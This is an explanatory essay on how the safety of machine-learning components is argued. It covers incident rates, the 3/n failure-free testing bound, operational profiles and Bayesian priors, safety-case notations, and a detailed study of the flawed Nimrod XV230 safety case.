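# How the Safety of Machine-Learning Components Is Argued: Incident Rates, Validation Tests and Safety Cases

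## What has to be shown when a learned component is called safe

Safety assurance is the part of engineering that gives people reasons to believe a system will not do unacceptable harm. It was developed for boilers, mines, aircraft and nuclear plants, and engineers now have to extend it to learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include the detector that picks out pedestrians in a car's camera image, the model that reads retinal photographs in a clinic, and the large language model behind a chat service. The language model is also a general-purpose model, because people use it for tasks its developer never listed.

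Nobody can predict what a learned component will do with its next input by inspecting its design. Its developer can measure how often it is right, but that measurement covers only the component, and the harm happens where the component is used, such as on a road or in a hospital ward. Much of the work in arguing that it is safe is showing how its measured accuracy relates to the risk of harm there.

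### Hazard, risk and "safe enough"

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Risk combines estimates of how bad that harm would be and how likely it is. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a language model whose output encodes bias against some groups. The biased output is the hazard, and she rates its risk as "critical" in severity and "occasional" in likelihood, where "occasional" means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten.

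Calling a system safe allows for some risk. Wilkinson, an Australian offshore-safety official, observes in *Safety Cases* (2002) that a society could probably reach absolute safety only by giving up hazardous activities. British regulators ask operators to reduce risk as low as is reasonably practicable, so a greater risk obliges them to spend more on controlling it. Aviation authorities set a fixed limit. According to *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015), US guidance requires failures that could prevent safe flight and landing to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operating life of all aeroplanes of that type. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a sample threshold for advanced AI models, under which the risk is unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten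 million per year. Somebody has to choose such a level, because tests and other evidence can only help show whether the system stays below it.

The level applies to a whole system in its setting. For example, a self-driving warehouse truck might travel at 3 metres per second and need 2 metres to brake. Its learned component can report people in the camera image up to 8 metres ahead, which leaves 6 metres, or two seconds, to report someone standing in the way. At ten images a second, the component has twenty chances. One missed image does no harm, but if it misses a man in white overalls against a white wall in all twenty, the truck hits him. If the owner doubles the truck's speed, the braking distance rises to 8 metres, because it grows with the square of speed, and no time is left to report anyone. The truck is now dangerous, although the component and its test score have not changed.

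A component can therefore only meet or miss requirements that engineers derive from the system around it. Khlaaf gives an example for a self-driving car. The system requirement describes what the car is meant to do, which is to move into the right lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement limits the harm it may do in the process. The car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The next step is to turn the safety requirements allocated to a component into a form that engineers can build to. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), a method for components that learn by trial and reward, devotes a whole stage to this step. In aviation the step is still unsettled. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*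 (2025) anticipates that regulators will want numerical safety targets for learned components, and notes that existing guidance leaves unclear how to derive valid performance requirements from them.

A component can also meet requirements that are wrong. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of a US model that helped decide which patients should get extra care. The model used patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because of structural inequalities, Black patients spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Better predictions of cost would not have helped. The paper also gives an aviation example in which the setting changed. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 had already performed well in a military tanker. But the subsystem had key differences in the MAX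 that Boeing did not communicate to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

### Where the assurance of ordinary software breaks

Aircraft software shows how engineers justify trust in a component whose logic they can inspect. The current guidelines, DO-178C, set 71 objectives for the most critical software. Developers refine the system requirements into software requirements, then a design, then code. They check that the software requirements omit nothing from the system requirements and add nothing without a reason. Records link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it.

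Rushby reported in 2015 that investigators had traced some serious aeroplane incidents to faulty requirements that the software implemented, but none to faulty software. The method shows only that code meets its requirements, so the engineers of the whole aircraft have to show that those requirements keep people safe. Engineers call the first task verification (did we build the system right?) and the second validation (did we build the right system?).

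Even hand-written software of moderate size has too many possible paths to test them all, but being able to read the code makes up for much of the missing testing. If a programmer writes "brake when the distance is under 8 metres", a tester needs to try only 8 metres and a few distances on either side. These tests can stand in for many others because the tester can see that the code treats all distances under 8 metres alike.

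With a learned component, the problem starts at the top of this chain, because there is no complete specification. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are a person, which is why the rule is learned from data. The training examples stand in for the specification, but they cover only some of the cases. General-purpose models are even further from having a complete specification. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers train these models on a low-level objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what they can do.

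Reviewers also cannot trace the requirement to report people in white overalls to specific lines of code, because the component's behaviour depends on a very large set of fitted numbers. Because nobody can read the logic, reviewers can no longer assume that a test result for one input holds for similar inputs. An image classifier can be right about one picture and wrong about another that looks identical to a person. Khlaaf mentions an argument that this lack of robustness may be inherent in how engineers currently build neural networks. If so, more training data will not remove it.

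Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a component and the data it encounters in use. A truck whose training images all came from one warehouse in summer may encounter winter coats, low sun through a loading door, or a new brand of reflective vest. Ordinary software can also work less well in a new setting, but its assumptions can at least be written down, whereas a learned component's assumptions are in its data and often go unnoticed. Lee and colleagues add that when a component is built on another company's model, the supplier may update the model without notice, so that the version in service is no longer the one that was tested.

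### Three kinds of evidence

Engineers who cannot show from a learned component's design that it is safe have to rely on evidence of how it behaves. They can count incidents in service, test the component before release, and write out how both kinds of evidence support the claim that it is safe.

An incident rate is the number of specified bad events divided by the exposure, which is the amount of use over which they were counted, such as miles, hours, patients or messages. Rushby cites figures for British boilers, which exploded 561 times in the ten years from 1866, killing 636 people, and 317 times in the ten years from 1886, killing 185. The counts alone understate the improvement, since there were presumably many more boilers by then, but we can't tell by how much without the number of boilers. An incident rate is valuable because it measures harm in the real setting, including the effects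 of every interaction that the designers overlooked. However, people have to run the risk before the rate can be measured, and for rare accidents the exposure needed is enormous, as calculated in the next section.

Validation testing checks, before release, whether the system does what its real use requires. It can stop a bad release, but it covers only a sample of situations, and only ones that somebody thought of. Two ideas from engineering keep the sample from being misleading.

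The operational design domain, a term from automated driving, is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system to work. For a warehouse truck, that might be indoor aisles, dry floors, normal lighting and speeds up to 3 metres per second. The operational profile is the probability of each kind of input in real use.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the profile matters. If inputs of kind *i* occur with probability *p_i*, and the component fails on a fraction *f_i* of them, its overall failure rate is the sum of *p_i* × *f_i* over all kinds. Suppose the truck's detector misses 1 person in 10,000 in the aisles and 1 in 100 at the loading bay, where the light is bad.

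| Where the truck meets people | Aisles | Loading bay | People missed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the test set | 95% | 5% | about 6 |
| In actual use | 70% | 30% | about 31 |
| With the bay ruled out of the domain | 100% | 0% | 1 |

The detector is the same in all three rows. A tester who reports the first figure for the warehouse is wrong by a factor of five, even though the arithmetic is correct.

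A failure rate for software is meaningful relative to a stated profile, even though software failures are systematic. Such failures have a definite cause in the design, and only a change to the design removes it. Khlaaf holds that it is therefore technically infeasible to measure the safety of software through random failures, as engineers do with hardware parts. The detector may indeed miss the same man in the same image every time, but the images arrive with some frequency, so its failures have a rate under that profile. The rate no longer applies if the profile changes. Khlaaf is right, however, that a failure rate does not reveal the design fault behind it.

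### The parts of a safety case

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system argue step by step from evidence that it is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Definitions vary little between fields. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes the UK defence ministry's definition in its plans for AI safety cases.

Safety cases come from British regulation. Nuclear engineers used them for plant designs after the Windscale accident of 1957, and an adequate case became a standard condition of a plant's licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes each operator's duty to submit a safety case to the regulator. Operating without an accepted case would be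 unlawful after November 1995.

A safety argument has the same structure for an oil platform as for a birthday cake. Suppose a neighbour bakes a cake for a party where one guest, Maya, has a nut allergy.

| Part | What it is | In the cake's case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is true or false | This cake is safe enough for Maya to eat |
| Context | The conditions under which the claim holds | This cake, at Saturday's party; Maya reacts to nuts and to nothing else |
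| Argument | The reason why the evidence supports the claim | Nuts could get in through the ingredients or from the kitchen, and neither happened |
| Evidence | The facts at the bottom | The labels on the packets; a look at the washed bowls and boards |
| Defeater | A reason to doubt some step | The chocolate came out of an unmarked jar |

The baker can answer this defeater by buying a labelled bar and starting again. Alternatively, Maya's parents can decide that the remaining doubt is small enough to accept, and the safety case should then record that decision. A more fundamental defeater would be another guest putting almond biscuits on the same plate. Every label would still be accurate, but the argument would fail because it assumed that there were only two ways for nuts to get in.

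Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams, in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), sets out its rules. A claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, the reasoning a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and a reference to evidence a "solution" in a circle. One example in the standard has the same structure as the cake argument. Its claim is that a system is safe because all its hazards have been eliminated, and it states the assumption that all the credible ones have been identified. The 2021 version also added a way to show challenges to an argument, called defeaters. In a machine-readable version of the notation by fortiss, a German research institute, a defeater can be raised against any element of the diagram, including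 context and assumptions.

The other notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), comes from the safety consultancy Adelard. Its claims can be as broad as the safety of a plant during shutdown or as narrow as "Unit testing is complete", both examples from Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. Rushby finds the two notations much alike, but says that CAE users put more effort into justifying each step and GSN users put more into the structure of the whole argument.

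The GSN standard acknowledges that drawing an argument as a diagram does not make it true. Most steps in a safety case are inductive, so the evidence strongly supports a claim without guaranteeing it, and Rushby notes that engineers have no agreed method for grading the strength of that support. Any weakness in the underlying tests and incident counts also weakens the case, and a badly made case can hide such weaknesses behind a tidy diagram, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recommends that engineers start the safety case with the first design decisions and maintain it until the system goes out of service. This is a heavy commitment for a learned component, because each retraining can change its behaviour on inputs it used to get right, so the old test results may no longer apply.

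## How much failure-free operation a safety claim needs

The safety figure engineers quote most often for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10^9) flight hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years at that rate, there is about a one-in-ten chance that a given critical system will fail catastrophically even once across the whole fleet. They consider the requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many such systems.

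However, the US guidance behind the figure excludes software faults. The software guidelines of the time set no number either. Their writers did not trust any available method of estimating software errors, so they asked developers to follow good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini reply that if the figure comes from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure, including software. How long would flight software have to run without failing to support a claim that it meets the figure?

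### Deriving the 3/n limit

Suppose the software has the same probability λ of failing in each hour, regardless of what happened in earlier hours. The chance that it runs for one hour without failing is 1 − λ. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − λ)^n, which is approximately e^(−λn) when λ is small.

Now suppose testers run the software for n hours and see no failure. The true rate could still be anything above zero, but a high rate makes such a clean run hard to believe. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a run this clean would have only a 5% chance of happening:

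e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n, or about 3/n

Lowering this limit to 10^−9 per hour requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years on one machine. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would also fall short. A one-in-ten chance of a failure at that rate over the fleet's whole life implies about 100 million flying hours, so even if no aircraft ever failed, the fleet would provide only about a thirtieth of the hours needed.

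The number 3 is for 95% confidence with no failures. It falls to 0.7 at 50% confidence and rises to 4.6 at 99%. If the testers see one failure, it rises to 4.7 at 95% confidence. The unit can be any kind of exposure, including messages to a chat model. A later section explains how the same limit determines how rare a fault a test of such a model can detect.

### What a clean record says about the future

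Littlewood and Strigini prefer to calculate how long the software will keep going. They start with an observer who has no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer's probability that the software survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the result is one half, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another 10,000 is 1 in 11. An observer needs to have seen 19,000 failure-free hours to be 95% sure of the next 1,000.

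An observer who does have an opinion of the software before the test can use the general formula ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a, where a and b describe that prior belief. It gives the probability that software that has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t. With a = 1, b acts as a number of failure-free hours that the observer credits to the software in advance. To claim an even chance of surviving another million hours, the observer needs b + t₀ to equal a million. A 1,000-hour test supplies a thousandth of that total, and the prior belief has to supply the other 999,000 hours.

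Some complex systems turn out to be extremely reliable. The Bell telephone switches in the US reportedly met their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even if developers achieved such reliability, nobody could know it until the product had been in service for a very long time.

### Three attempts at a shortcut

Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, reach the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They use a stricter requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, or 10^−10 per hour. At that rate, a single test machine would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 machines running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one. They then examine ways to reduce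 the amount of testing needed.

One approach is to extrapolate from the bugs already found. A program fails less often as programmers fix it, and a reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extend the curve and find that the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but testers would have to wait about 340,000 years to see the 23rd bug. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause the most failures show up first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the program less. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

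Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli accept this arithmetic but not the assumption that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so different teams make mistakes on the same ones. To prove that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to measure them directly, which takes as much testing as before.

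The third approach works only for some systems. The required testing depends on the number of inputs, which testers can sometimes supply much faster than they arrive in real use. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years of testing would take 16 days. An aircraft's flight control already receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate would save no time.

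Testing can still support some claims under the 3/n limit. Under British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini, plant designers were never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and had to add separate safeguards for any further risk reduction. Supporting a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands takes 30,000 failure-free demands, which a test laboratory can often manage. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. He adds that standards will probably not require this because it is unlikely to be practical in every case, so engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

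### The same sum for cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'.

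| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human one, given a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

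The figures in the second row are larger because a rate can only be estimated from events that happen. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 observed deaths. The figures in the third row are larger still because the developer has to distinguish 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles from 1.09, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

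A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Cars from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, drove 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

The 275 million miles is the minimum a developer would need, and a good car would probably fail the test. A car with a true death rate 20% below the human rate has only a 9% chance of driving that far without a death, and a car with half the human rate has a 22% chance. The human rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that matched the drivers of that year would have been much less safe than the drivers of 2013.

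A developer can do enough testing to show a low crash rate, but this is evidence about the death rate only if the two rates rise and fall together.

### What retraining does to the sum

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and the tests resemble real use. Retraining a learned component puts each assumption in doubt.

The independence of the trials is doubtful even before any retraining, because the warehouse truck's twenty images of the same man against the same wall are closer to one trial than to twenty. Retraining adds another dependence between trials. When the component misses someone in a test, developers tend to add similar images to the training data and run the test again. The new version then passes partly because they have fitted it to that test, so a clean result on the old test images no longer supports the 3/n bound.

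A failure-free record is also evidence only about the version of the software that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make ordinary software worse by any amount, and that the only way to trust the fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards. A programmer who changes one line can at least argue that the rest of the program is unchanged, but retraining can change every parameter of a model at once. Suppose the developer retrains the driving model in the 100 cars every month. Each version then drives about 1.8 million miles. If nobody dies, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that this version kills fewer than 164 people per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate. To support a stronger claim, the developer has to combine the miles of many versions, which assumes that no later version is worse than an earlier one.

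A failure rate also holds only for the operational profile under which it was measured, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict failures in one environment from tests in another. Developers often retrain because the use has changed, for instance when the truck moves to a new warehouse, and their test images then come from the old warehouse.

### Starting from a cautious prior belief

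Because direct testing requires so much failure-free operation, engineers look for other evidence to add to it. Littlewood and Strigini's formula already allows for prior belief, but the observer has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one belief that the evidence supports, and the method then uses the least favourable full set of probabilities consistent with that belief.

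Take the claim that a car's death rate is no higher than the human rate, p. Before any driving, the assessor is confident to degree θ that the rate is at most a tenth of that, ε = p/10. In the least favourable case, a good car has a rate of exactly ε, and a bad car has one just above p, where it is most likely to drive cleanly and pass for good. A clean run of n miles has probability e^(−εn) for the good car and e^(−pn) for the bad one. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the claim after the run are

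θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

For 95% confidence the odds have to reach 19 to 1, which gives the number of miles.

| Confidence beforehand that the rate is at most a tenth of the human one | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

A strong belief reduces the 275 million miles by nearly three-quarters, but a weak one makes no difference. The belief must also be that the car's failure rate is well below the target. If the assessor is 90% sure only that the car meets the human rate, then ε equals p, the exponent is zero, and no amount of failure-free driving raises the confidence above 90%.

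The method therefore depends on justifying the prior belief. One source of evidence is the developer's record with earlier products built in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n earlier products succeeded, an observer with no other information should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes out of eight. For the belief in the example, that means eight earlier driving systems, each ten times safer than people, and showing this for even one of them would take billions of miles. The observer also has to assume that the new product is of the same kind as the old ones, and nobody has a measure of similarity for software.

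Engineers can also base the belief on analysis of the design. In ordinary software, they might argue from proofs that a small program probably contains no faults, so that ε is zero, but nobody could say this of an image classifier. Three decades later, Strigini still distrusts such analyses. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025), a talk on work with Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo, he observes that the expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are often wrong.

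### Weighting cells of the input space

Testers can also get more out of each test by dividing the inputs much more finely than into aisles and loading bay. Each cell then contains nearly identical inputs that should all get the same answer. Testers still weight each cell's failure rate by how often its inputs occur, and add up the results. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds a reliability model for classifiers on this basis. The model combines the operational profile with evidence of robustness to small changes in an input, and gives the probability that the classifier will misclassify a random input from real use.

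Robustness tests usually check whether any small change to an input can fool the classifier. Most classifiers can be fooled this way, so the result is of little use for measuring risk. Dong and colleagues need the share of small changes that fool the classifier, because they can use that share as a term in a sum.

Testing by cell reduces the amount of labelling people have to do. Normally, a person has to mark who is in each new photograph. But if every image in the cell around one photograph of a man in white overalls should also count as "person", a program can generate thousands of variations and check them without human help. Testers can also reuse the results when the profile changes, by updating the cells' weights and recalculating the total.

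Weighting alone does not lower the 3/n limit. If testers pick inputs in proportion to real use and see no failures, the limit is the same whether or not they sort the inputs into cells. The saving depends on the generated variations resembling the differences that occur in a real warehouse, and on untested cells behaving like the tested ones. The testers also need to know the profile, which is feasible for a truck in one building but much harder for all the images a car's camera may take. After retraining, they have to rerun the cell tests, but a computer can do most of that.

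### Adding evidence from operation

Test results describe the component alone, but in use a monitor may catch some of its mistakes. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to account for both the test results and the monitor. Its invented example is a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. The component is allowed to miss a sign without warning the car at most 0.2% of the time, and the developers want to show with 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit.

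Let m be the miss rate from testing, o the share of use outside the operational design domain, d the share of misses that the monitor catches, and g the share of outside use that the car detects. The chance of a missed sign with no warning is then at most

m(1 − o − d) + o(1 − g)

The formula treats the component as always wrong outside its domain, since nobody has tested it there. Each new piece of evidence changes the maximum tested miss rate allowed.

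| Evidence included, each row adding to the one above | Highest acceptable m |
|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is outside the domain | 0.15% |
| A monitor catches at least 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning detects about half of the outside use | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test images have wrong labels | 0.15% |

The monitor and the positioning together raise the acceptable miss rate by two-thirds, but the wrong labels cancel the whole gain. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case for labels too, in which every wrong label hides a miss. A developer in this position might gain more from rechecking the test images than from a better monitor.

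The share of outside use is the weakest number because it rests partly on expert judgement. If it were 0.4% instead of 0.05%, undetected outside use alone would exceed the 0.2% limit, and no test result could support the claim. The monitor's 30% comes from about 200 misses in testing, and the developers have to assume that it will catch the same share on the road. The target of two missed signs in a thousand is also modest. It is far less strict than one failure in a billion hours, and the rest of the car would have to make up the difference.

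If someone notices and reports every failure, time in service counts towards n just as test time does, and it automatically has the right operational profile. Kalra and Paddock therefore suggest pilot studies before widespread use. A developer could begin with a few cars and add more as the clean miles accumulate. The public would bear a risk at each step, because after n clean miles the 95% limit still allows for three deaths in the next n miles.

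## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that was accepted and wrong

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

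### Fuel next to a hot pipe

XV230 had been in service since 1969. Its cross-feed duct, a pipe carrying air at about 400 degrees, ran through the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment that also contained fuel couplings. Designers increased the danger over time by fitting the duct in about 1969, adding an air-conditioning pack in about 1979 that drew hot air through the duct in flight, and adding permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

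Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from a different tank, which overflowed during refuelling. The fuel would have left through a valve just ahead of the bay, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in through joints and seals. The next most likely source was a leaking coupling inside the bay.

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, observes in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* that there is at least an even chance that no part of the aircraft failed. The valve and the duct both worked as designed. Engineers could have measured each part's reliability perfectly and still missed the danger, because it came from where the parts were and how crews used them.

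### How the hazard got through

Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. BAE Systems did the first two phases of the work, the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

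BAE's analysts listed the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73. According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, they never assessed it properly. They left it "open", meaning nobody had decided what to do about it, and "unclassified", meaning it had no risk rating. They left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The Review also found that at the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

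The project team then had to rate the remaining hazards itself, and it rated H73 "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that they had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and should have graded it higher, which would have led to further action.

Some of the safeguards that made the risk look acceptable did not exist. The Military Aviation Authority compares the safety case with the real aircraft.

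| Statement in the safety case | The real aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the bay | The bay had neither |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight for air conditioning |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
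| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

If the last figure is a rate per aircraft, thirty leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours a year, or about 3,400 aircraft in the air day and night. The analysts also left out the overflow from the valve, although crews had already seen fuel escape from it during refuelling.

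A mechanic could have corrected the first row by looking into the bay, and a pilot could have corrected the second from memory. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, worked on the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

### The assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway"

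Haddon-Cave attributes this carelessness to a belief, shared by almost everyone involved, that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought the safety case was only documenting what they already knew.

A long record can be good evidence, as the 3/n limit shows, but only about the conditions it covers. The refuelling equipment became permanent only in about 1989, so the earlier years provide little evidence about overflows. The air force also used the Nimrod much more heavily from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the airframes were getting old. The relevant exposure for this hazard was the number of flights on which ageing aircraft refuelled with the duct in use, which is far smaller than the number of flights in 30 years.

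The record was not clean either. Fuel leaks had been common since the 1970s, and people had stopped treating them as warnings. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct burst in another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call". Management did not monitor the trend in leaks or analyse past duct failures, according to chapter 13 of the Review. The absence of a fire was therefore the only part of the record taken into account, although leaks and duct failures could lead to one.

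### Arguing towards a conclusion

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. The people who wrote them set out to argue that a system was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. Some consultants wrote at great length to justify their invoices and to give the report what he calls a "thud factor". The safety cases gave minor hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, which made the catastrophic ones easy to miss. People could access the full Nimrod safety case from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

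He also warns that diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation can be self-fulfilling, because the people who draw them start from the claim that the system is safe. Some that he saw were yards long. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, had warned in 2008 that such colourful diagrams make both the people who draw them and their readers overconfident.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes the best-known criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that they encourage confirmation bias, because people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

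The Nimrod case supports her only in part. BAE's analysts carried out a hazard analysis, the kind of work she recommends, and found the right hazard, but then failed to assess it. People who were sure that the aircraft was safe would probably have been careless with any method. But the safety case gave them a reason to classify an open hazard as "tolerable", because a finished document needed a classification for it.

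Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He points out that the problems were old. Witnesses at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had said that operators left their safety cases to consultants and that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. Feakins and colleagues see a similar risk of "paper safety" in the safety cases proposed for advanced AI models, which a later section discusses.

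### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Very little research has tried to find out whether safety cases prevent accidents on the whole, according to *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020). The main study of their effectiveness, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own work. Habli and colleagues regard reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully as little more than detailed anecdotes.

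All three researchers work at York, where much of the method was developed, so they have no obvious motive to understate the evidence. They reject some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible concern. They also take seriously the view that regulators should instead put the effort into detailed, prescriptive standards for each industry.

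It would be very hard to test directly whether safety cases reduce accidents. Suppose they halve the rate of serious accidents, and researchers compare two groups of systems with equal exposure, one with safety cases and one without. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 50 accidents in the group without safety cases and 25 in the group with them. The groups would also have to be alike in every other way that affects safety, and companies rarely publish their safety cases or share their data.

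Habli and colleagues note that most other safety activities lack such evidence too. They propose studying the steps through which a safety case is supposed to help. For example, researchers could observe whether writing one leads engineers to understand their system better, and compare the result with what a sceptic would predict. Until someone does this work, the existence of a safety case is weak evidence that a system is safe, and readers have to judge the case by its content.

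### Recording a doubt and resolving it

In December 2009, the defence secretary told MPs that the government would respond to the Review by, among other things, creating a military aviation authority (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). Haddon-Cave had also recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would concentrate on managing risk and stop assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. Other responses to confirmation bias change how people work on the argument.

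One reply is to write defeaters into the safety case. Nobody did this for H73, but an entry might have looked like this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim in doubt | The cross-feed duct is hot only during engine start |
| Defeater | Crews may also use the duct in flight, to supply the air-conditioning pack |
| How to settle it | Ask the crews at Kinloss and check their operating procedures |
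| Finding | Crews routinely use the duct throughout the flight |
| Decision | The defeater is correct: withdraw the claim and reopen H73 |

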